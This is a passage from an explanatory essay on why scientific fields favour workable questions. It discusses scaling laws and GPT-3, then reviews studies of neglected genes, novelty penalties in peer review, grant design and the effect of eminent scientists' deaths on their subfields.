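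### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a computer can do many of these multiplications at the same time. An ordinary processor handles only a few at once, while a graphics card handles thousands, because video games need similar arithmetic for every point on the screen. Nobody designed the cards for AI, and for decades the researchers who needed such hardware had no market large enough to pay for its development.

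Hooker's argument also applies to ideas that fail to catch on. Companies now design chips around the calculations that standard neural networks use, which makes other approaches more expensive to try. She cites capsule networks, a design from Hinton's group that ran badly on the available chips and software. Researchers who might have improved it faced slow experiments from the start, as Moravec had with his vehicle.

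The word "lottery" slightly overstates the role of luck, because running well on cheap hardware is a real advantage in a tool. But people also treated the contests as evidence of what neural networks could do in principle, and here Hooker has a point. Large networks would have been able to recognise photographs in 1990 if anyone had been able to train them. The games industry only affected when researchers found that out.

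Dotan and Milli add that the scoring rule helped. ImageNet ranked entries by accuracy alone, regardless of how much computation or data they used. A contest that limited either might have kept the older methods competitive for longer, and some researchers would have thought it fairer.

### How "wait for more compute" became a project

AlexNet gave people reason to think larger networks would do better, but no way to tell how much better. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on datasets of many sizes. In all four areas, the error fell along a regular curve as the data grew. Better designs lowered the curve but did not seem to make it steeper.

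A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published several in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for models that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Performance depended mainly on the size of the model and the amounts of data and computation, and some trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. The shape of the network had little effect within wide limits.

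For GPT-3, which OpenAI announced a few months later, Gwern gives this version of the law:

*L* = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

*C* is the computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

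Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. At that loss, the model gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of about 18 per cent. With a thousand times more computation, the loss would be 1.24 and the probability about 29 per cent. Every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about a tenth, so halving it takes nearly two million times as much.

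A laboratory can find the curve without paying for the large model. If it trains three small models with 0.1, 1 and 10 petaflop/s-days and measures losses of 2.87, 2.57 and 2.30, the three points form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Extending the line to 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the computation GPT-3 needed, gives a loss of 1.73. The three small models together use about 0.3 per cent of that computation. The laboratory can also repeat the exercise with a different design and spend its money on the one with the lower predicted loss.

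Scaling laws gave supporters of scaling work to do instead of waiting. The machine Moravec proposed could not have tested his view, but a scaling law predicts the loss of each larger model, so training that model tests the prediction. If the next one, trained with 100 petaflop/s-days of compute, had a loss of 2.20 instead of the expected 2.06, supporters of scaling would have to explain the difference. A student can measure a scaling curve for a thesis, and a manager can show it to an investor.

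The forecasts predicted a model's loss but not its abilities, which investors might have wanted to know. Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.73 whether a model can translate or do arithmetic. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what abilities would appear at GPT-3's size, and couldn't say what a model a thousand times larger would learn.

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) made the broader argument that, in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods that built in human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. He added that most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, yet far more becomes available "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project".

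That phrase closely fits the suspicion about research fields. A researcher who has to show results in three years does well to add knowledge by hand, so a field of such researchers will keep choosing the method that loses over ten years. But Sutton picked his cases from fields where computation had already won and left out problems where adding computing power had failed, so his essay can't show how often the advice works. It also gave researchers no specific project to start on, whereas the scaling laws did.

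### Who built GPT-3, and why them?

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. OpenAI released the paper in May 2020 without a blog post. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) says that most researchers found it disappointing because they saw a huge increase in size and only moderate gains on benchmarks. Benchmark results had revived neural networks in 2012, but GPT-3's scores gave little indication of how flexibly it could follow instructions or pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

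Opinion changed once outsiders could try the model. Within about half a year the paper had won a best paper award, and people had begun to call the result obvious. This account of the change in opinion is Gwern's impression, and he had taken the model seriously from the beginning, so he may remember the sceptics as more numerous than they were. His observation that nobody else had built a comparable model even a tenth as large by late October 2020, five months after the paper, is easier to check.

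GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train, more than nearly every university group could afford. But cost doesn't explain why OpenAI went first, because Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had more money and computing power.

Gwern thinks Google Brain and DeepMind lacked conviction. On his account, Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, wanted work that would soon be useful in products. DeepMind expected to need a series of separate inventions, each imitating some ability of the brain, and saw computing power as a tool for finding them. Only OpenAI believed that simple methods and scale might be enough. Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet before joining OpenAI, also said that once the data and computing power existed, what was missing was "conviction".

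It is easy to credit people with conviction after they turn out to be right. OpenAI's leaders also had firmer grounds, since Kaplan's scaling curves were available before GPT-3 appeared. But Baidu had published scaling curves in 2017 and had not built such a model, so the curves alone were not enough to get one built.

Gwern also gives a good explanation based on incentives. OpenAI could not beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach and would have ended up insignificant anyway, so it had little to lose if scaling failed. DeepMind had secure funding, a large staff and a plan that seemed to be working, so it had more to lose by changing course. Bao and colleagues' finding that the most productive researchers changed least fits the same pattern. A belief in scaling was probably necessary to make the bet, but OpenAI risked much less by acting on it than DeepMind would have.

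The others accepted scaling when the evidence, and then the competition, became hard to ignore. By 2022 Google and DeepMind had both trained larger language models than GPT-3. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google merged its two laboratories and directed them to build a competitor. It had had the money, hardware and evidence for some time, but ChatGPT gave it more to lose by holding back. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* had predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to such models, and a later note calls this its most important wrong prediction.

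### Was the scaling view simply correct?

The central claim of the scaling hypothesis was correct. Simple learning methods became far more capable with much more compute and data, though many experts had said they wouldn't. Some research areas lost their purpose as a result. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* gives the example of automated searches for better network designs, which used a great deal of computation and gained less than enlarging a standard model.

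But enlarging a network had not always worked. Very deep networks were hard to train until researchers found ways to keep the correcting signals from dying out or blowing up as they passed through the layers. Someone who built an enormous network on a huge computer in 1995 would probably have been disappointed. Solving these training problems took the kind of technical work that would be unimportant if a crude version of the scaling view were true.

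The first advice about how to scale was also wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra computation to train larger models, with a smaller increase in data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, beat one four times its size that had used the same amount of computation. For two years laboratories had been building models that were too big for their data. Further work on scaling laws exposed the error, much as Peirce's reasoning about tests that require few resources would suggest.

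Predictions that the gains from scaling would run out have also fared badly. François Chollet, a prominent deep learning researcher, told Koch and Peterson that the field had been "in diminishing returns territory for years". In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Chollet has a better case for his other prediction, that people would eventually have to explore new directions. The acceleration came with models trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering, which is a different method from training ever-larger models to predict text.

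Better methods therefore account for part of the progress, as McCarthy would have expected. Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly by underestimating how fast methods would improve. But methods and computing power are hard to separate, because researchers find better algorithms largely by training models and comparing the results. A laboratory with ten times the computing power can try ten times as many methods at a given model size and keep the one with the lowest loss curve.

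## Do scientists avoid important questions that are hard to work on?

The history of AI is a single case, so it can't show how often fields drop an idea and later take it up again. Several research groups have approached the wider question by counting what scientists choose to study. Human genes suit this method well, because biologists have had a nearly complete list of them since the Human Genome Project ended in 2003. Databases include even the genes that nobody has written a paper about, so researchers can count the neglected ones. Most fields have no comparable record of the questions they neglect.

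### Genes that few people study

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, asked how far a gene's physical, chemical and biological features explain the attention it gets. They collected 430 such features for nearly 13,000 human genes, including each gene's length and how much of its protein cells make. They trained a statistical model on nine-tenths of the genes and used it to predict the number of papers on the rest. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Just 15 features gave almost the same accuracy, and biologists already suspected that all 15 made genes easier or harder to study by traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in laboratory animals and other model organisms raised the correlation to 0.87.

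Funding followed the same pattern. Known links between genes and diseases predicted, with a correlation of 0.43, how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene. A model that used only the genes' features and the dates of the first papers on their animal counterparts, with no disease data, had a correlation of 0.70.

Favoring convenient genes would do little harm if they were also the important ones, and to some extent they are. Stoeger and colleagues counted a gene as potentially important if people rarely survive or thrive without a working copy, or if genome-wide surveys had linked it to a human trait. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to meet these tests, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied.

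The comparison is suggestive, but attention doesn't have to be proportional to importance. If one gene has a 30 per cent chance of mattering and another has a 10 per cent chance, a researcher with time for only one should choose the first. If everyone in a field chose this way, the first gene would get far more than three times as much attention as the second, even though no one was avoiding anything important. This might still be a bad division of labour, as with Kitcher's chemists.

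The better evidence of avoidance is that genes stayed neglected after the original reasons for neglecting them had gone. About 27 per cent of the genes had received less than one paper's worth of attention (a paper on ten genes counts as a tenth of a paper for each). For 83 per cent of these, large-scale experiments had already produced data that a biologist could use to plan a study. Yet the 16 per cent of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015.

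*Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* gives a more charitable explanation. It finds that neglected genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, active in fewer tissues and under weaker evolutionary constraint (natural selection has done less to preserve them). These properties make a gene harder to study with standard tools, such as comparisons with other species. But weak constraint is also some evidence that a gene matters less, so some apparent avoidance of difficulty may be a reasonable judgement about importance.

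### Dropping a gene after finding it

Genome-wide experiments test thousands of genes at once, so researchers don't have to choose a few beforehand. If scientists neglected some genes only because there was no first result to build on, these experiments should have ended the neglect.

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined which genes from such experiments were named in published papers. In 148 studies that measured gene activity, 18,295 genes gave a statistically significant result at least once. The titles and abstracts of the papers named 161 of them. The small number means little by itself, because an abstract has no room for thousands of genes, but those 161 were much better studied than the full set, which was about as well studied as human genes in general. Later papers that cited these experiments named 692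 of the genes, and these were also well known. Three other kinds of genome-wide experiment showed the same preference for familiar genes.

Here the experiment was already finished, so the lack of a first project can't explain the neglect, though the lack of a follow-up project might. Richardson and colleagues checked 45 factors that might influence which genes get named, and 33 of them mattered in at least one kind of experiment. Among the yes-or-no factors, the most informative was whether a public catalogue offered a plasmid for the gene, a loop of DNA that biologists use to put a gene into cells. Scientists may sensibly prefer genes with tools available, but laboratories also make plasmids for the genes they already study, so the tools may be a result of the attention as well as a cause.

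Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations, although authors might also worry that such papers will attract few. For genome-wide experiments, the choice of gene made no clear difference to citations. More seriously, Stoeger and colleagues found that junior scientists who published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to go on to lead their own research groups. Both findings can be true, because citation counts leave out the years a student spent on an obscure gene without publishing a paper on it.

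This is probably the best evidence here that scientists neglect genes out of habit rather than because of practical constraints. But Richardson and colleagues measured attention by titles and abstracts, where authors may mention a famous gene because readers will recognise it. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports similar neglect early in the pandemic, but it was not yet possible to determine how important the ignored genes were to the disease.

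### Important problems that attract a crowd

In structural biology, the study of the shapes of large molecules, the most valuable projects have many people working on them. We would not expect this if scientists avoided important questions in general.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined 20,434 structures, nearly all of them proteins, from a public databank. They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations, using only what scientists could have known beforehand. Compared with projects at the 10th percentile of potential, those at the 90th were about 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, up from roughly 6 per cent. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, judged by how sharp the data were and how well the model fitted them.

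Quality might also fall because important proteins are harder to solve, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that were tasked with solving a wide variety of structures and cared less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less steeply as potential rose, which suggests that racing caused at least part of the decline. Other teams later redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

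So scientists do pursue important questions, at least when they know how to answer them and expect other scientists to care. But the databank contains only structures that somebody has solved, and Hill and Stein measure potential by expected popularity. Their measure can't identify a very important question that nobody yet knows how to approach.

Hill and Stein left membrane proteins out of their sample, though these are more relevant to neglected questions than the proteins they kept. Membrane proteins sit in the fatty layer around cells and don't dissolve in water, so they are exceptionally hard to purify and crystallise, which the usual X-ray method requires. They make up nearly 25 per cent of all proteins and an even larger share of drug targets, but only 1.5 per cent of the structures in the databank. Biologists clearly thought these proteins mattered, but lacked a good way to work on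 them.

This fits the claim that fields put less work into questions without near-term projects, but it doesn't prove it. A databank of successes doesn't show whether nobody tried to crystallise a missing protein or a dozen laboratories tried and failed. If thousands of people tried and failed, the field did not avoid the question.

### What unfamiliar work earns

Unpublished failures also complicate the best-known study of risk in science. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans analysed 6.46 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013 preprint; article published in 2015). They treated two chemicals in the same abstract as linked, and checked whether earlier papers had linked them. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of links repeated known ones, 12.4 per cent joined known chemicals in a new way, and 1.8 per cent involved a new chemical.

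These shares hardly changed, although the number of untested pairs grew from 22 times the number of known links to 188 times. That growth isn't enough to show that scientists were failing to take up new opportunities, which Foster and colleagues conclude even after allowing for pairs that a chemist could dismiss without an experiment. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, so 1,000 chemicals make about 500,000 pairs and 10,000 make about 50 million. Chemists don't have more hours to test a longer list, and Foster and colleagues didn't measure how many of the new pairs were worth testing.

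In their data, papers that only repeated known links received an average of 8.38 citations over three years, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. For a scientist who cares only about citations, a project on a new link is worth choosing if its chance of being published is at least 76 per cent of a safe project's chance (8.38 divided by 11.00). For a new chemical, the threshold is 65 per cent. If safe projects have an 80 per cent chance of being published, a project on a new link would need at least about a 61 per cent chance, and one on a new chemical about 52 per cent.

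Foster and colleagues think risky projects probably fail more often than that, so repetition is the better choice for a steady career. They could not check this because failed projects left no abstracts. They also examined papers by winners of 137 prizes and found more new chemicals in them than in the literature as a whole. The hope of a prize may therefore explain why any scientists take risks, much as a few big successes kept risky science going in O'Connor's simulations. But the prize data leave out everyone who took the same risks and failed.

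None of this shows that the neglected pairs were important. A chemist can link two chemicals for the first time and learn nothing of interest, and repeating a known link may be a careful test of a doubtful claim. A scientist quoted by Inside Science similarly objected that "step-wise progress may sometimes be more important than disruptive innovation". Scientists who prefer familiar chemicals are being cautious, but they are only sometimes avoiding an important question.

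### How a decent answer can end the search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that a group of sensible people can search where it is easiest to look, like the foolish searcher in the joke usually used to illustrate the streetlight effect.

In one example from their model, five people choose among five projects, each with a 70 per cent chance of being worth nothing, a 10 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 15. They choose twice, and after the first round everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth. People who pick the same project each receive its full value. With no information at the start, the five try different projects. Each can expect 3.6 in the first round and about 11 in the second, when everyone copies the best project found, for a total of 14.6.

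Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. Choosing it twice gives 12. Trying an unknown project first gives an expected 3.6, followed by 15 if that project was good or 6 if it wasn't, for an expected total of 11.4. Everyone therefore takes the sure 6 and nobody explores, so the accurate information leaves each person with 12 instead of 14.6.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this on 180 people, who searched for gems hidden behind mountains on a screen. Revealing a gem of middling value cut the share of hidden mountains that groups explored by 39 percentage points, and their chance of finding the best gem by 56 points. Group earnings fell by about 5 per cent. Revealing a poor gem did no harm. The effect disappeared when only the first person to choose a mountain got paid, so the competition that lowers quality in structural biology may also push people to explore.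 However, the participants knew the odds, whereas scientists rarely know how likely a better answer is. The experimenters also chose payoffs for which their theory predicted that revealing a middling gem would do harm.

Tangier disease, a rare disorder that leaves people with extremely little HDL cholesterol, may be a real example. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1 and then focused much of their attention on it. The cause is a different gene, ABCA1, which researchers identified only in 1999. By contrast, early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, produced only weak leads, so scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

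To find out whether this pattern is general, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores published links between genes and 5,519 diseases by the strength of the evidence. They called the top tenth of scores breakthroughs and the next three-tenths medium. Diseases whose best lead by 2000 was medium were 10.5 percentage points less likely to get a breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads, and took 1.7 years longer on average. The paper's abstract and introduction give 16 points and 2.8 years, which don't match its main results.

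Perhaps some diseases have medium leads because they have no single strong cause to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues tried to rule this out. Scientists study a human gene earlier when mice have a version of it, so they used the share of such genes with medium scores to predict which diseases would get a medium lead early. The estimated effect rose to 60 points and nearly 16 years. But the comparison group also includes diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000, which were the majority of the whole sample. Weighting the earlier estimates by those proportions gives a gap of about 54 points before any correction for cause and effect, so the larger figure adds little evidence. The scores also rise with the number of supporting sources, so a gene can score well partly because many people studied it.

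The smaller estimates still fit the theory, and so does a drop of about 24 per cent in the number of new genes explored each year after a medium lead appeared. Each scientist who follows such a lead is using existing data sensibly, but the group is worse off, because everybody would benefit if somebody else looked elsewhere.

### Following the data

AI tools may draw scientists further toward questions that already have plenty of data, since most of the tools need a lot of it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, accepted by *Nature*) searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for signs of AI use. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

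Hao and colleagues measured breadth by using a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers with similar content lie close together. They then measured how widely batches of papers were spread. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63 per cent less widely than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular result without building on each other's work.

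The amount of AI work a topic attracted had almost no connection with the topic's original impact or funding priority, but it was connected with how much data was available. Hao and colleagues worry that this draws scientists away from questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce.

The study doesn't show that this has happened, though the worry is reasonable. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by anything like 4.63 per cent. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, which may make their questions look more alike than they are. Hao and colleagues also can't fully separate the effect of AI from the kind of scientist who adopts it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, depending on how researchers use it.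 The two results are compatible because each paper can be more novel while the papers as a group cluster more tightly.

The obvious choice for a biologist with a new pattern-finding tool is to work on questions that have data available. This counts as avoidance only if the biologist would have worked on a more important question without the tool, and nobody has measured whether this happens.

### What would a direct test need?

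These studies measure topics, novelty, citations and speed. They seldom measure whether a neglected view was correct, and none of them involved asking scientists what they believe. They give fair support to the claim that scientists work more on what is easier to study, but provide little evidence about whether fields come to disbelieve views that offer no projects. Findings about neglected genes also show only where effort went, because a gene is a topic and not a claim that can be right or wrong, such as "this gene causes Tangier disease."

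A direct test would start following claims like the second one before anyone knew whether they were true, and would track both scientists' belief in them and the effort spent on them. First, people with no stake in the claims would rate how credible and important each one was, and separately estimate how much time, money and equipment a first study would take. The record of effort would have to include rejected proposals and failed experiments. Researchers would also have to determine which claims were true by a method that didn't depend on how much attention each claim had received.

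Genetics could provide a fairly good test of this. Suppose geneticists in 2005 had listed 400 proposed links between genes and diseases that experts considered equally credible and important. Biologists had good tools for studying 200 of them and poor tools for the other 200. Twenty years later, a very large survey of human genomes tested all 400 and confirmed 40 in each group. If scientists had seriously investigated 35 of the true links in the first group but only 8 in the second, the field would have neglected correct views because they were hard to work on. If regular polls of geneticists also showed belief falling faster in the second group, without new evidence against those links, the field would have been losing faith in correct views as well.

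If the survey instead confirmed 40 links in the first group and only 5 in the second, workability would have been a useful clue to which links were real, one the experts had missed, and scientists would have been right to follow it.

Structural biology offers a simpler test, limited to whether scientists put less effort into problems that are hard to work on. Cryo-electron microscopy, which can reveal a protein's shape without a crystal, made it practical to determine the structures of many membrane proteins that had been difficult to study with X-ray methods. Counting the laboratories that tried to determine these structures before and after this change, including those that failed, would show how many biologists had been waiting for a workable method.

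## Do reviewers, funders and senior scientists hold back unfamiliar work?

Biologists may keep to familiar genes partly because they expect other people to reward them for it. Reviewers decide which proposals get money, funders decide how long researchers have to produce results, and senior scientists can make a field unattractive to newcomers. Some studies of these influences have stronger designs than the counts of topics and citations, because they use random assignment or sudden, unplanned events.

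### Low scores for the most novel proposals

A reviewer who rejects a novel proposal may dislike novelty or may have spotted a bad idea, and nobody knows the proposal's true quality. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, dealt with part of this problem by randomly assigning proposals to reviewers. They worked with an American medical school that was inviting research ideas on diseases of the hormone system. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals, and 142 of the school's faculty each scored 15 of them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

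A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then measured novelty by the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that, with other features held equal, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. A small increase in novelty raised scores when novelty was low, but the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

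This result is weaker than the design suggests. Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random but couldn't do the same with novelty, and they say they can't rule out that highly novel proposals are worse on average. They also had the background data for this analysis on only 689 of the 2,130 scores. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores cover roughly 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth may have been about ten. Having 14 scores for each proposal gives a good idea of what reviewers think of it but doesn't increase the number of proposals being compared.

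The finding on expertise is firmer because it rests on random assignment. Reviewers whose publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about 0.9 points lower than those whose work was furthest away. Experts promoting their own specialities would have scored it higher. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more faults. Experts might also mark down close rivals, but they were no harder on novel proposals than other reviewers were, so there is little sign that they were guarding established ideas.

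One way to test whether reviewers underrate novel proposals is to follow what happens after funding. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (2019) examined hundreds of thousands of American government grants and found that those with more novel summaries led to more highly cited papers. Reviewers may have held novel proposals to a higher standard, so that only the best got through, or they may have judged them fairly and novel work may attract more citations in general. The rejected proposals could settle the matter, but they aren't in the data. These proposals matter because researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects, according to earlier work that Boudreau and colleagues cite.

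Reviewers also disagreed widely. Differences between proposals explained only 26 per cent of the variation in scores. Some funders have responded by drawing lots among proposals that pass a first review, arguing that panels can't reliably rank them. The British Academy began trialling this in 2022 and reported more applications and a wider spread of winners. It will take longer to learn whether the winners did more unusual research.

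### Judging a project before and after the work

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a grant to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH awarded the grant and advised him to drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. When he applied for renewal in 1984 with strong results, the new review began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells this story and acknowledges that it may not be typical.

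In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021), Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom explain why the same project can look poor to reviewers in advance and excellent afterwards. In their model, a result is valuable if it changes what other scientists believe. Suppose a scientist thinks a surprising claim has a 40 per cent chance of being true, while her colleagues put it at 10 per cent. Confirming the claim would be worth 10 units to the field, and failing to confirm it would be worth nothing. She could instead do a safe project worth 2 units that everyone thinks has a 90 per cent chance of success.

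| | Long shot | Safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value by the scientist's own estimate | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Expected value by the panel's estimate | 1.0 | 1.8 |

If colleagues judge a scientist's work only after it is finished, she will choose a project they think is unlikely to succeed, because their doubts would make its success more impressive. If she needs their money first, the same doubts count against that project, and they will fund a safer one. Most scientists need a project that can survive both kinds of review, so they give up many of the questions on which they disagree with their colleagues.

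The scientist in the model may be wrong. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the panel has saved the field from a bad bet. Review in advance holds back correct views only to the extent that scientists know more than the panel about their own long shots.

Gross and Bergstrom's other reason why paying for finished work favours safe projects is that a community can't tell whether a researcher failed through bad luck or idleness. If a funder pays 10 units for any result, a safe project with a 90 per cent chance of success earns 9 units on average. To make a project with a 10 per cent chance equally attractive, the funder would have to pay 90 units for its success, and nine in ten of the people who tried it would get nothing.

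### How long recognition takes

Even novel work that eventually succeeds may go unnoticed at first. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked 15 years of citations to 661,643 papers published in 2001 across all the sciences. They treated a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper, going back to 1980, had cited together. They gave a new pair more weight if the two journals had little in common. Eighty-nine per cent of the papers had no new pairs. They called a paper highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1 per cent of its field.

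They illustrate the measure with a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a slicing blade inside an electron microscope so that the microscope could photograph brain tissue layer by layer. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, and each combined the same materials science journal with a journal in another field, such as neuroscience. The method became important for mapping connections between neurons, but the paper didn't reach the top 1 per cent of biology papers by citations until 2012.

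That delay was common. In the first few years, highly novel papers were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and after 15 years they had 57 per cent higher odds of being in the top 1 per cent, which means about 16 in a thousand would get there instead of 10. They also had 15 per cent higher odds of ending up among the least cited tenth, rather than in the broad middle. Novelty was therefore risky, and a funder that judged papers after two or three years would have seen its drawbacks but missed most of its benefits.

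Highly novel papers had 95 per cent higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but no clear advantage in their own. They appeared in journals with impact factors (a measure of a journal's recent citations) about 17 per cent lower than those of similar papers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a field's established ideas create resistance to novel work. Another explanation is that a paper combining, for example, neuroscience with materials science is more useful to people outside the mainstream of both fields. Publication in a prominent journal didn't remove the delay, which suggests that editors were not its only cause.

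All these papers were published, so the study leaves out any that editors rejected. It also measures value by citations, but a novel paper can be widely cited and wrong.

### Grants that tolerate failure

If early judgements put people off novel work, longer grants should encourage it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. Ordinary NIH grants typically lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project, and reviewers often wanted preliminary evidence that it would work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, chose people instead of projects. It usually appointed them for five years, let them change direction, and gave anyone it dropped another two years of funding while they looked for support elsewhere.

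HHMI's first review was lenient in practice as well as in policy. About 15 per cent of investigators lost their appointment at the end of the first term, and those who had achieved more were not clearly more likely to keep it. At the second review, 28 per cent of those remaining lost their appointment, and those who had achieved more were more likely to keep it. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

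The study followed 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group came from 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended mainly on grants such as the NIH's. The researchers left out people with no close counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

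HHMI investigators increased their output of papers by 39 per cent more than the comparison group, and their output of papers in the top 1 per cent by citations by 97 per cent more. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They changed research topics more, and their papers had newer keywords.

The extra failures are important evidence because, if HHMI had only picked better scientists, we would expect more successes but not more failures. Still, HHMI's judges might have been good at spotting people who were about to take risks anyway. The appointment also came with generous funding, prestige and advice from leading scientists, and the investigators did not publish more papers per dollar. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from patience and how much from money.

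The timing does fit the argument about patience. The two groups performed about equally for three years after the appointments, and HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A review in year three would therefore have shown no benefit from the longer grants. Delayed citations would make this problem worse, because a scientist who published a highly novel paper in the second year of a three-year grant would have to apply for renewal when such papers tend to look unimpressive.

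HHMI could be patient because it had other evidence that its investigators were working. They published 29 papers on average in their first five years and had excellent records before that. This avoids Gross and Bergstrom's problem for a small elite. A funder would find it harder to offer the same terms to an unknown scientist without such a record.

### What enters a field after a star dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still active in research. For each scientist, software identified small subfields of papers on similar subjects, 3,076 in all. The study compared these with about 31,000 subfields whose leading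 scientists were still alive.

After a star died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Collaborators had written about a ninth of the papers, so for every 100 papers a subfield would have produced, it lost about two from collaborators and gained about eight from other people. The new papers came mostly from established scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and the increase was largest among the papers that later did best.

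| Later citation rank of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom three-quarters | No clear change |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but brought ideas from outside it. The growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work. But these papers didn't overturn the subfield's accepted views, so they are weak evidence that the stars had been protecting false views.

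Star scientists seem unlikely to have kept outsiders away by directly controlling funding or publication. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH review panel, and another three edited journals. Outsiders' work increased more after the death of a more highly cited star, which led Azoulay and colleagues to conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They also found signs that a star's well-placed collaborators could keep outsiders away after the death, but those comparisons are less certain.

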